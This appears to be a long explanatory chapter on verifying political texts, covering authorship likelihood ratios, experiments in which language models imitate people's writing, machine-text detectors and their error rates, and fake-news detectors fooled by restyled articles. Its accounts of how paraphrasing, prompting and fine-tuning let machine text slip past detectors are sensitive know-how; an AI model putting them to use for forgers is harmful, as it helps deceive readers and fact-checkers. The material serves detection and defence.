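The probability that Pellow wrote the letter depends on the other evidence as well as the likelihood ratio of 1/100. If the checker had started with odds of 99 to 1 that he wrote it, because two trustworthy witnesses watched him sign it, the ratio would leave a probability of about 50%, not 1%. A linguist should therefore report the ratio and leave the other evidence to the person judging the case.

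The ratio also depends on who "somebody else" might be. If the comparison texts all come from other councillors, the ratio shows whether Pellow or another councillor is the more likely author, but not whether the words came from his press officer or a language model told to write like him. To test for an imitation, the checker needs to know how closely imitations usually match the real person's style.

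### Six tests of GPT-4o's imitations

Zeng and Nini measured this with three collections of ordinary writing: emails by 76 employees of the American energy company Enron, text messages by 46 people, and tweets by 60 people in Britain. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o samples of a target's writing and a text by another person, and asked it to rewrite that text as the target would. They tried four kinds of prompting, from a single sentence to having the model draft several plans and versions and choose among them. They then ran six verification methods on the rewritten texts, three that count features and three that use neural networks.

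Most of the likelihood ratios favoured a different author, in all three collections and with all four kinds of prompting. The elaborate prompts had no consistent advantage over the single-sentence prompt. The methods rejected the fake tweets most firmly and the fake emails least firmly. One of the neural methods, AdHominem, often gave inconclusive ratios close to 1.

Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than real texts by the wrong person. On the Enron emails, a neural method called LUAR had a 69% higher rate of correct rejections for imitations than for real emails by other employees. For a method that counts sequences of nine characters, the rate was 40% higher. These gains partly reflect a low starting point. A rate can't exceed 100%, so LUAR must have correctly rejected no more than 59% of the real emails. Two other methods, LambdaG and a version of the impostors method,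 did slightly worse on the imitations than on real texts.

Zeng and Nini attribute the failure of the imitations partly to lexical diversity, or how varied a text's vocabulary is. They measured it in three ways, including the number of different words divided by the total number of words. By all three measures, GPT-4o's texts were more varied than the targets' own. People reuse the same phrases and ways of joining sentences. GPT-4o could copy a noticeable habit from its samples, as Starbuck did with the semicolons, but it didn't repeat itself as its targets did. A method that counts shared sequences of characters therefore found too few.

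The two neural methods that did best may have detected signs of machine writing in general, as well as the absence of the target's style. If so, they would be less useful against a rival councillor who forges Pellow's letter without AI, and they might reject a letter that Pellow wrote and had a language model polish.

The experiment has other limits. For each collection, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite the same source text for every target, so any peculiarity in that text affected all the imitations. They chose to study a forger with little skill, and did not fine-tune a model. They also did not test human readers. Relatives and colleagues may well accept a message that these methods reject, just as British readers accepted imitations of *Question Time* panellists.

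### Newer models and copied sentences

Gupta and Ishihara tested more recent models, using the product reviews by 100 Amazon customers described earlier. To define a successful imitation, they first used LUAR to measure the distances between real reviews by 2,144 people. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two by different people. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, though some pairs fell on the wrong side of it. They counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the customer's real reviews was below that threshold.

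Each model wrote 400 reviews of roughly 700 words, half from simple prompts and half from prompts with detailed style advice and an instruction not to copy.

| Model | Average distance, simple instructions | Average distance, detailed instructions | Success, simple | Success, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.31 | 0.30 | 29% | 36% |
| Claude Opus | 0.38 | 0.37 | 2% | 3% |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
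| GPT 5.2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.45 | 0.53 | 3% | 0% |

The models other than Gemini produced reviews that differed from the target's writing about as much as a stranger's would, or more. Gemini came closer mostly by copying. It reproduced 690 sentences exactly even when the instructions forbade it, and made small changes to others, such as turning a customer's "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part" into a sentence about "the developers". The other models mostly reused fewer phrases than the customers repeated between sets of their own reviews, which fits Zeng and Nini's explanation.

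If a forger assembles a letter from sentences that Pellow really wrote and adds one false promise, an authorship verification test may correctly detect Pellow's style and still mislead the checker. To detect such copying, the checker can search Pellow's published letters and speeches for each sentence of the disputed letter. Several exact matches would suggest that someone had put it together from his old texts, but a single stock phrase would prove nothing, because politicians repeat themselves.

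These results also show why passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Gupta and Ishihara chose customers whose real reviews were all within the threshold of each other, so a genuine review by one of them would almost certainly pass. But about a third of Gemini's imitations passed too. If the only alternative is an imitation by Gemini, a pass has a likelihood ratio of only about 3, which would raise the probability that the customer wrote the review from 80% to 92%. Against an imitation by Claude Opus, which passed 2.5% of the time, the ratio would be about 40. A checker rarely knows which model a forger used, so should assume it was one that imitates well.

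The models would probably have done worse at imitating most people, because Gupta and Ishihara picked the 100 most consistent writers, whose reviews were only 0.131 apart on average. They found that more consistent customers were easier to imitate, but that having a more distinctive style made no reliable difference. A politician who has repeated the same rehearsed lines for years may therefore be an easy target. But consistency also helps the checker, because it justifies a stricter threshold. Even Gemini's reviews were on average more than twice as far from the customers' real reviews as those reviews were from each other.

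In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) report that more elaborate attacks succeeded much more often, fooling a verification program about half the time on average and up to 78% of the time.

How elaborate the attacks were probably doesn't explain the difference, since more elaborate prompts gave GPT-4o no consistent advantage, and Alperin and colleagues used smaller models. Their test was easier to pass. They attacked a single neural program, and Zeng and Nini found that such programs differ a lot. Their passages of fan fiction were only about 250 tokens long, which gave the program little evidence. They also set the program to accept two texts as a match at a score of 0.29, well below the more obvious 0.5. This balanced its two kinds of error on ordinary texts, but let an imitation pass with only a modest score. A checker can reduce these risks by using several different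 methods and treating a result close to the threshold as undecided.

### When other people write the politician's words

Politicians often publish words that their staff wrote. Iakovlev and Littvay (2026), in *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry*, studied 886 reports issued in the name of Hungary's human rights ombudsman, each of which also named the official who drafted it. When the researchers arranged the reports by their three-character sequences, the test separated the work of several drafters, even though the same man had issued all the reports.

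The same thing could happen with Pellow's letter. If his press officer writes most of his correspondence, the known texts will mainly show the press officer's habits. A letter that Pellow wrote himself might fail the test, while a forgery by the press officer would pass. The result would also change if Pellow hired a new press officer. Before running any test, the checker should try to find out who drafted the known texts.

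Speeches are harder still, because several people may draft them and the speaker then changes them during delivery. Politicians also tell their writers how to write. *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024) reports that President Lyndon Johnson asked his writers for four-letter words and paragraphs of four sentences. Iakovlev and Littvay could not sort Donald Trump's scripted campaign speeches, or 466 speeches by Hungary's then prime minister, Viktor Orbán, into groups by speechwriter. An office can evidently produce a fairly uniform voice. That might help a checker recognise an outsider's forgery, but the researchers didn't test this.

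Researchers found a clear difference between Trump's scripted and improvised speeches. They used video to sort 23 speeches into 14 with a teleprompter and nine without, and the two groups didn't overlap on their map of styles. The scripted speeches closest to the improvised ones were those in which he had left the script most often. So a politician can have at least two measurable styles, and a checker who compares an offhand remark with prepared speeches might wrongly reject it.

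Social media accounts also mix several people's writing. During the 2016 campaign, Trump usually tweeted from an Android phone and his staff from an iPhone. Iakovlev and Littvay compared 4,000 of these tweets and found that those from the two phones differed mainly because the staff used more links and hashtags. When the researchers removed these, most of the difference in character sequences disappeared. Much of the staff's prose imitated Trump's, including his insulting nicknames for opponents. A checker who treated every tweet on the account as Trump's own would have based the comparison partly on his staff's imitations.

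Some evidence suggests that people who do the same job keep their personal styles. Wang cites a study of six White House press secretaries who remained clearly recognisable despite doing the same work in the same setting, and whose stylistic preferences lasted at least a year or two. But the study covered their own speech, not texts that a team had drafted for someone else.

When speech is transcribed, the transcriber decides where sentences end, whether to keep false starts and how to punctuate, so a measure that relies on commas may reflect the transcriber's habits. Comparing speech with writing is also unreliable. One program in Wang's survey ranked pairs of written texts correctly 80% of the time, but only 62% of the time when the test included comparisons between speech and writing. Known remarks from the same series of transcripts are therefore the best comparison for a disputed remark.

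Editing by a language model can make it harder to identify who wrote a text. In one study that Wang cites, heavy rewriting by a model cut a program's accuracy at identifying bloggers by 66.5 percentage points, while a grammar corrector cut it by 15.

### Short quotations and large archives

The remark attributed to Pellow, "If folks want a swim, the sea is free. And that's that," has twelve words. *GerAV* (Kiefer, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), a large set of tests built from German social media posts, left out anything shorter than 25 words. The standard methods had an F1 score of about 0.78 at 25 words, rising to almost 1.0 at 900 words. For comparison, a program that always answered "same author" would score 0.67, because half the pairs in these tests were by the same author. A small open-weight model that Kiefer and colleagues fine-tuned for the task beat GPT-5 by 0.08, so asking a general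 chatbot who wrote a text is not the best option.

*AuthBench* (2026), a test covering many languages and genres, shows a similar pattern. Its results are given as equal error rates, meaning each program's error rate when it is adjusted to wrongly accept and wrongly reject equally often. The best program's rate was 10.4% on short texts and 4.8% on very long ones. At the 10.4% rate, a verdict of "different author" has a likelihood ratio of 0.104 ÷ 0.896, or about 1/9. With the earlier odds of 4 to 1, that verdict would leave about a 32% chance that Pellow was the author, compared with 4% for the long letter. With only twelve words, the ratio would probably be so close to 1 that the test would be useless.

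A large archive of a politician's writing can partly make up for the shortness of a disputed text. Alonso-Fernandez, Belvisi and colleagues (2020), in *Writer Identification Using Microblogging Texts for Social Media Forensics*, found equal error rates above 20% with only a few tweets from each person and below 15% with hundreds. In *The Trumpiest Trump?* (2019), a program trained on thousands of tweets by each of 15 people judged the authorship of single tweets, averaging 19 words, with 90% accuracy. If its errors were evenly divided, a match would have a likelihood ratio of about 9, which is useful but far from conclusive. Neither result shows how well the programs would detect deliberate imitations.

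A forger could fine-tune a model on the same archive, and the experiment with prize-winning authors suggests that this could work much better than prompting. *GPT as ghostwriter at the White House* (Savoy, 2024) compared real State of the Union addresses by presidents from Reagan to Obama with ones by ChatGPT, and found that ChatGPT's remained distinct even when it was asked for a particular president's style. ChatGPT's addresses had more nouns and fewer verbs, and used "we" too often. Neither Zeng and Nini nor Gupta and Ishihara tested a model fine-tuned on one politician's speeches, so their results are reassuring only about forgers who rely on prompting.

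## Testing whether a machine wrote the text

Unlike an authorship test, a machine-text detector needs no samples of Mayor Pellow's writing, so it is quick to use and a platform can run one on thousands of posts.

### Grover, which wrote fake news and detected it

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes Grover, a language model trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles, along with each article's headline, authors, date and web domain. Given a headline and a newspaper's domain, Grover wrote a matching article in roughly that newspaper's style. Raters gave human-written propaganda articles an average of 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and gave Grover's versions of the same articles 2.42.

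The researchers then trained the same network to sort articles into human-written and machine-written. After training on 5,000 of each, it sorted new articles with 92% accuracy, while the best detector built on a different model reached 73%. A Grover detector was right about 90% of the time on articles by a Grover model of its own size. Its accuracy rose above 98% when the model that wrote the articles was smaller than the detector and fell below 81% when that model was larger.

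Grover could detect its own text partly because of how it generated words. It sampled each word only from the likeliest options, which together had a probability of, say, 96%. People occasionally use less likely words. If each word a person writes has a 96% chance of being among the likely ones, the chance that a 100-word passage contains no unlikely word is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 1.7%. A long article without any unlikely words is therefore probably machine-written.

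To use this clue, a detector needs a good estimate of which words the writing model would have ruled out. Zellers and colleagues found that a detector given at most a few hundred articles from the largest Grover model did no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. They concluded that developers should release strong generators so that defenders could train detectors with them.

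### Detectors that measure predictability

Some detectors need no training examples. They use the probability that a language model assigns to each token of a text, given the tokens before it. These probabilities tend to be higher for text written by another model than for text written by a person.

*DetectGPT* (2023) introduced a method for testing whether a language model wrote a passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which presents a faster successor, breaks the original method into three steps. The program makes slightly reworded copies of the passage, has a language model calculate the probability of the original and of each copy, and compares the results. If a model wrote the original, almost any small change tends to make it less probable, because the model had already chosen wording close to a local peak in probability. This pattern is much weaker in human writing.

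Plain predictability fails when the subject is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a passage by GPT-4 about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The words look surprising to a program that hasn't seen the request, so it takes the passage for human writing. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by using two similar language models and dividing one measure of surprise by another:

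B = log PPL ÷ log X-PPL

The numerator, the log-perplexity, is −(1/L) Σ log p(xᵢ), where L is the number of tokens and p(xᵢ) is the probability that a model gave to the actual next token. It measures how surprising the text is. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, is −(1/L) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log qᵢⱼ, where pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ are the two models' probabilities for each possible token j at position i. It measures how surprising one model's predictions are under the other, and so how much surprise to expect from any machine writing at that point.

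The capybara passage had a surprise of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text. But its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected surprise of about 3.0. Human writing scores around 1 on average, and Binoculars flags anything below 0.901, so it correctly flagged the passage as machine-written.

Binoculars also flags text that models have memorised. Hans and colleagues tested it on 11 famous texts, and it classified three as machine-written, including the US Constitution, which scored 0.76. A speech that quotes scripture or a constitution at length could therefore look machine-written.

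### Detectors that learn from examples

Other detectors, such as Pangram, are classifiers that developers train on large collections of human and machine text, as Zellers and colleagues did with Grover. During training, the program adjusts its internal numbers until it labels most examples correctly. It can pick up patterns that no researcher has thought to describe, but its output usually doesn't show the reasons for a label. Hans and colleagues add that classifiers trained on one model's output often fail on another's, so developers need to keep adding new examples.

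Since 2026 a checker has also been able to ask a general-purpose model. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave 72 models the same instructions and asked each whether a person or a machine had written a text. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, was right 94% of the time, about as often as the specialised detectors, and it can also quote the passages that led to its verdict. Cheaper and open-weight models did worse, so accuracy depends heavily on which chatbot someone uses.

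The strongest models can often also name the company whose model wrote a text. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, opinion pieces and news articles. Fable 5.2 named the right company for almost every text from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, but for only 35% of texts from the other eight developers. It attributed nearly everything by Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, to Anthropic's Claude. An investigator could easily blame the wrong company when an operation runs an open-weight model on its own servers, as CopyCop did.

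### How accurate current detectors are

Researchers can measure false positives by running detectors on texts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, because almost nobody published machine-written prose before then. *Echoes of Automation* (2025) did this with about 17,000 *Washington Post* articles from 2012 to 2017. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram 4 with a free model from the same company on 20,100 web pages from before 2022.

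| Texts | Detector | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *Washington Post* articles | Binoculars | 0.04% |
| *Washington Post* articles | GPTZero | 0.12% |
| *Washington Post* articles | Fast-DetectGPT | 2.97% |
| Web pages | Pangram 4 (paid) | 0.01% (2 pages) |
| Web pages | Open Pangram (free) | 7.9% (1,593 pages) |

A detector can wrongly flag far more human text in practice than its advertised error rate implies. Visokay and colleagues set the free model to flag 1% of the human texts in a standard test collection, but on real pages from before 2022 it flagged 4.5% of those in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Its false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that it was reacting to page templates rather than prose. A newspaper that wants to use a detector should first test it on a few thousand of its own old articles.

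Catching machine text is harder to test, because researchers need examples that resemble what people will encounter. Desai and colleagues pooled 36,427 documents from 24 collections, including news, essays and fiction. Pangram 4.1 caught 97% of the texts that a model had written from scratch, without flagging any of 9,687 human texts in English. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon also caught 97% and flagged one human text. One of the researchers works for Pangram's developer and another for Google DeepMind, so independent tests are a useful check.

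A detector's catch rate depends on which machine texts researchers choose to test it on. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 machine texts, a quarter of which were news articles. With a sample that small, the true rate of false positives could be as high as about 1.5%. Visokay and colleagues tested detectors on RAID, a large collection of mostly older machine text from which *Synthetic Sources?* also drew its human sample. Binoculars and the free Pangram model each caught about 72% of the machine text. Their figures for Pangram 4 work out at about 87%.

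There is less evidence about very recent news. Desai and colleagues tested models on 1,000 news articles that had appeared after all of those models were released. The leading models agreed with Pangram on 93% to 98% of the articles, but nobody knew who had written them. Two detectors can agree and both be wrong, especially if a new model's style is unfamiliar to both.

Some detectors offer a "mixed" verdict for text that a person and a machine both worked on. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. Both detectors rarely labelled an essay "AI", but false positives rose considerably when the researchers also counted "mixed" as AI. With GPTZero, counting both "mixed" and less confident verdicts made false positives about ten times as common. A checker should therefore treat "mixed" as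 much weaker evidence than "AI".

### What a flag is worth

Suppose a fact-checking group runs a detector on 10,000 political statements, of which language models wrote 200. The detector catches 90% of the machine-written statements and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,800. It produces 180 correct flags and 98 wrong ones, so people wrote about a third of the flagged statements (a precision of 65%).

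Now suppose that forgers have restyled all 200 machine-written statements. In the experiment with prize-winning authors, fine-tuning cut Pangram's detection rate from 97% to 3%. At that rate, the detector would find 6 of the 200. It would still wrongly flag the same 98 human statements, so fewer than 6% of its flags would be correct.

| Caught | False positive rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision | Missed |
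|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% | 20 |
| 3% | 1% | 6 | 98 | 6% | 194 |
| 90% | 0.01% | 180 | 1 | 99% | 20 |
| 3% | 0.01% | 6 | 1 | 86% | 194 |

A very low false positive rate, like those of the best current detectors, solves the problem of false accusations but not of missed texts. If 2% of statements are machine-written, and a detector catches 3% of those and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones, a statement that passes the test still has a 1.96% chance of being machine-written, so the pass is practically worthless.

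Some kinds of restyling weaken detection much more than others. When Hans and colleagues asked a model to write like the astronomer Carl Sagan or like a pirate, the share of text that the detector Binoculars caught fell by at most one percentage point. Prompting for a style therefore seems to leave most of the statistical signs of machine writing in place. Paraphrasing has a larger effect. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors, Few-Shot and Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), three of the better detectors caught between 81% and 84% of machine text after light rewording, but only 52% to 71% after heavier rewording. Newer detectors may catch more than 3% of fine-tuned text.

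Many restyled articles begin with something a person wrote, such as the false note about bacteria in the Dunmere pool or the news stories that DC Weekly's operators fed to their model. Desai and colleagues tested such texts separately. Three of the best general-purpose models recognised 81% to 83% of them as machine prose, compared with 97% to 99% of texts that a model had written from scratch. Some of the misses are excusable, because the collection included texts in which a model had changed only about 2% of the words.

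Wrongly flagging human writing as AI-written matters most when someone acts on a single result. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review days after the award because a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI. Visokay and colleagues, who describe the case, found no final decision.

Detectors give much firmer evidence about a whole website than about one article. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts, a site with 200 human-written articles should get about two flags. Suppose that it gets 110. A checker can estimate the share of machine-written articles by correcting for both kinds of error:

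(share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (share caught − false positive rate)

Here the estimated share of machine-written articles is (0.55 − 0.01) ÷ (0.90 − 0.01), or about 61%. The checker still can't be certain about any particular article, but can be confident that the site relies heavily on a language model. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction that also allows for uncertainty about the error rates.

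### Short texts

Detectors need long passages for the same reason that authorship tests do. In the calculation for Grover, a 100-word passage by a person has only a 1.7% chance of containing no unlikely word. For the twelve words attributed to Pellow about swimming in the sea, the chance is 0.96¹², or about 61%, so the absence of an unlikely word in his remark would be very weak evidence that a machine wrote it.

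According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), most detectors recommend a minimum length because they are unreliable below it. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, suggests at least 300 words, and few damaging quotations are that long. Binoculars detected more machine-written text when Hans and colleagues gave it longer extracts, and Visokay and colleagues left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text. The documents that Desai and colleagues used averaged 751 words, so their results are little guide to a post on X.

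### Writers who are not native speakers

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences, which makes their prose more predictable. In a 2023 experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), researchers ran seven detectors on English-test essays by non-native speakers. The detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these as machine-written, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. When the researchers simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged many more of them, so simple wording was at least part of the cause.

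Some detectors still mistake non-native speakers' writing for machine text, while others rarely do. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, examined 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a native speaker had edited it. They measured false positives on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none of the originals, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and RoBERTa, an old classifier, flagged 93%. Four simple measures of predictability flagged practically all of them.

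These results don't by themselves prove a bias against non-native speakers, because Park and colleagues had no comparable manuscripts by native speakers. A detector that flags 93% of manuscripts by non-native speakers may flag nearly as many by native speakers. Editing cut the false positive rate from 17% to 8% for a detector called MAGE but raised it from 25% to 32% for Fast-DetectGPT, so more fluent English doesn't always protect a writer from being wrongly flagged. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

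Evidence on the best detectors is more reassuring. Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of a set of learners' essays, with or without grammar corrections. Desai and colleagues' collection of human texts includes 657 essays by learners of English, and Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the English texts that they trusted to be human. Turnitin found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, but it was testing its own product. Some autistic writers also say that people and detectors mistake their prose for a machine's, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. If a Dunmere councillor had learned English as an adult, a flag from an old or free detector on one of her short posts would deserve very little weight.

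### True and false text in the same style

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not identify false statements. In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Schuster and colleagues (2020) start from evidence that people write differently when they lie, and that programs can sometimes detect the difference. They argue that a language model, however, writes in the same style whether a claim is true or false. If honest and dishonest people use the same model, a detector that recognises the model's style can't tell their texts apart.

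To test this, Schuster and colleagues took CNN articles that came with questions about their contents and had Grover write a one-sentence answer to each. They threw out the 29% of answers that made no sense and labelled the rest true or false. The true answers represented what a responsible user would publish after checking the model's output, and the false ones what a malicious user would keep. They then trained Grover's detector to tell the true answers from the false ones.

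In another test, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting some uses of "not" or "no" and adding the same number elsewhere, in places where the word was plausible according to a language model. This reversed the meaning of several statements but changed very few words. For comparison, they also tested the detector on articles in which a model had written only a short passage at the end.

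| What the detector had to tell apart | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Human articles and ones with about 1% machine text at the end | 95% |
| Human answers and Grover's answers | 83% |
| Grover's true answers and its false answers | 71% |
| Original articles and ones with 10 reversals | 65% |
| Original articles and ones with 2 reversals | 53% |

The detector could find a single machine-written sentence at the end of a 500-word article, but it performed close to chance at telling whether two statements had been reversed in meaning. Its 71% accuracy at telling true answers from false ones overstates its ability, because false answers tended to be longer, and a program that looked only at length reached 56%. On answers of up to ten words, the detector's accuracy fell to 62%.

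People needed outside information too. A volunteer who judged Grover's answers without looking anything up had an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. Another who could consult other sources scored 0.84. The exact gap is uncertain, with one person in each condition and about 100 examples, but the result supports the advice to check a claim before analysing its prose.

The models in these experiments are now very old. A modern model knows many facts that Grover didn't, so it might reject a false answer because it knows the right one. That would be fact-checking, and it wouldn't help with a new claim about Dunmere's swimming pool. The central argument gets stronger as more honest people use language models. Visokay and colleagues estimate that about 24% of web pages contained machine-written or machine-edited text in August 2026, as did nearly 6% of pages on American government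 sites. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from American newspapers in the summer of 2025. About 9% showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers, so the *Dunmere Courier* could easily be using it too.

### Machine-written statements in two parliaments

Politicians' genuine statements are also increasingly machine-written. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) examines written statements to the UK Parliament and motions by members of the Swedish parliament. All these texts come from the official record, so they are certainly authentic.

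The researchers trained one classifier for each language. They took 1,400 texts per country from before 2021, had a model summarise each one, and had models write new texts from the summaries. The classifier is unusually simple. It adds up a weight for every word and pair of neighbouring words:

s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often a word or pair appears, wᵢ is its weight, and α is a constant. If s is zero or more, the classifier labels the text machine-written. Each weight starts at (machine count − human count) ÷ (machine count + human count), so a word that appears 30 times in the machine texts and 10 times in the human ones starts at 0.5. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. Anyone can look up which words produced a result, but a single word rarely decides it. The models tended to write "United Kingdom" where human authors wrote "UK", but replacing "United Kingdom" with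 "UK" in one machine-written passage only lowered its score from 13.6 to 8.8.

Suvanto and colleagues then ran the classifiers on 4,209 British and 13,565 Swedish texts from 2021 to April 2026. They judged each text as a whole and also counted the texts with at least one paragraph that looked machine-written.

| UK statements | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.1% | 2.4% |
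| 2022 | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 2023 | 0.1% | 4.4% |
| 2024 | 0.3% | 6.1% |
| 2025 | 0.2% | 8.1% |
| 2026 (to April) | 2.1% | 15.5% |

| Swedish motions | Whole text flagged | At least one paragraph flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.03% | 1.0% |
| 2022–23 | 0.1% | 1.7% |
| 2023–24 | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| 2024–25 | 4.7% | 8.0% |
| 2025–26 | 6.5% | 9.4% |

The earliest row of each table is the error check, because those texts predate ChatGPT. The classifiers wrongly flagged only one whole text in each country. At paragraph level, they flagged 2.4% of the British statements from 2021, presumably all by mistake. ChatGPT came out a month before the end of 2022, so most of that year's 3.5% must be mistakes too.

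Edinburgh Napier University's *Calls for greater transparency* (2026) reported that 243 of about 4,200 British texts contained AI-assisted content. If the 2021 error rate held throughout, about 100 of those 243 would be false alarms. The rise to 15.5% is still far too large for that error rate to explain. The Swedish figures for whole texts are even more convincing, because they grew from almost nothing, with hardly any errors at the start. The two countries' rates aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers and languages differ. The classifiers also can't show whether a model wrote a passage from scratch or heavily edited a person's draft.

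Suvanto and colleagues searched the texts for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "language model", read every match, and found no disclosure of AI use. A checker therefore can't assume that people wrote all of an official statement because it has no AI label.

As more politicians use language models, a detector's flag becomes weaker evidence of forgery. Suppose that 80 of every 100 forged statements contain machine-written text, that the detector makes no mistakes, and that a checker initially thinks a statement is equally likely to be forged or genuine. If 5 of every 100 genuine statements contain machine-written text, a flag raises the probability of forgery to 94%. If 15 do, the probability is 84%, and if 50 do, it is 62%. If Pellow's office started drafting all its letters with a language model, a flag on the letter promising the pool site would make it slightly more likely to be genuine.

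## Judging whether a story is true when its style has been changed

Most fake-news detectors predict whether a story is true from its text alone. They are usually classifiers trained on articles already labelled true or false.

### Why detectors learn style

The easiest way to label articles as true or false is by their source. In Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), a widely used collection, the false articles come from satire, hoax and propaganda sites and the true ones from reliable outlets. The two groups differ in tone as well as accuracy, and tone is much easier for a program to learn.

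Suppose that a training set has 100 true stories and 100 false ones, and that 90 of the false stories have lurid wording but only 10 of the true ones do. A program that calls every lurid story false, and every other story true, gets 180 of the 200 right without checking any facts. Training rewards anything that reduces mistakes, so it does little to make the program learn more. If a forger rewrites all the false stories in sober prose, the program misses every one of them. If somebody also makes all the true stories lurid, it gets all 200 wrong.

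Style does reveal something about the outlet. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, cites a 2018 experiment in which measures of style separated fiercely partisan news from mainstream news with an F1 score of 0.78, but fake news from real news with a score of only 0.46. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) calls such cues shortcuts and tests how far seven detectors depend on them, using 16 collections of misinformation. Lai lists sentiment, topic and how predictable the text is as other shortcuts, and reports that detectors got much worse when researchers manipulated these cues.

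### Restyled news against 13 detectors

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how well detectors judge news stories whose style no longer matches their true or false label. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite false stories in the style of CNN and true stories in the style of the *National Enquirer*, an American tabloid, while keeping the content the same. They ran 13 detectors on the original and restyled versions of three collections: LUN, PolitiFact (450 political articles) and GossipCop (7,916 celebrity stories). Ten of the detectors were trained on the original articles, and the other three were general language models asked whether each article was real or fake.

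The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for finding false stories and for finding true ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. Half the stories in each collection are true and half are false, so guessing at random scores about 50 and giving every story the same verdict scores about 33.

| Detector | PolitiFact, original → restyled | GossipCop, original → restyled | LUN, original → restyled |
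|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (trained) | 87.4 → 76.2 | 74.1 → 71.0 | 82.1 → 52.5 |
| KPT (trained) | 87.7 → 74.4 | 74.2 → 71.6 | 84.1 → 52.2 |
| GPT-3.5 (untrained) | 69.6 → 42.1 | 56.3 → 39.6 | 80.0 → 59.6 |
| LLaMA2-13B (untrained) | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |

Every detector got worse on every collection, with losses ranging from 2.6 points (KPT on GossipCop) to 38.3 points (LLaMA2-13B on LUN). RoBERTa lost 30 points on LUN but only 3 on GossipCop. Wu and colleagues attribute the large losses on LUN to its mixture of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each of which has a recognisable style that a detector can learn instead of content. Celebrity news is often breathless whether or not it is true, so a detector trained on GossipCop probably relies less on tone and therefore loses less when the style changes.

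These losses overstate what a forger could achieve, because a forger has no reason to make true stories look like tabloid gossip. Wu and colleagues also tried the *New York Times* as a disguise for false stories and *The Sun*, a British tabloid, as a disguise for true ones, which gave four combinations. RoBERTa's scores on LUN were as follows:

| | False stories as CNN | False stories as the *New York Times* |
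|---|---|---|
| True stories as the *National Enquirer* | 52.5 | 53.6 |
| True stories as *The Sun* | 68.3 | 69.5 |

Changing which respectable outlet the false stories imitated moved the score by about one point, while changing which tabloid the true stories imitated moved it by about 16. More than half of RoBERTa's 30-point loss therefore depended on rewriting true stories in the style of the *Enquirer*. The table can't show how much the respectable styles lowered the score, because the false stories imitated a respectable outlet in all four combinations.

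GPT-3.5 wrote all the restyled articles, so the detectors may also have reacted to signs of machine writing, which don't show whether an article is true. Lai mentions earlier work in which fake-news detectors flagged true articles as fake after a language model had paraphrased them.

### Training a detector to ignore style

Wu and colleagues responded by building SheepDog, a detector that learns from several versions of each training article:

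1. GPT-3.5 rewrites the article once in a sober tone ("neutral" or "objective and professional") and once in a lurid one ("sensational" or "emotionally triggering").
2. The detector, a RoBERTa model, estimates for each of the three versions how likely the story is to be false.
3. Training adjusts the detector to reduce a total penalty, called the loss, which has three parts: L = L_style + L_news + L_attr.

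The style term penalises the detector for changing its verdict between versions:

L_style = ½ [KL(ỹ_R, ỹ) + KL(ỹ_F, ỹ)]

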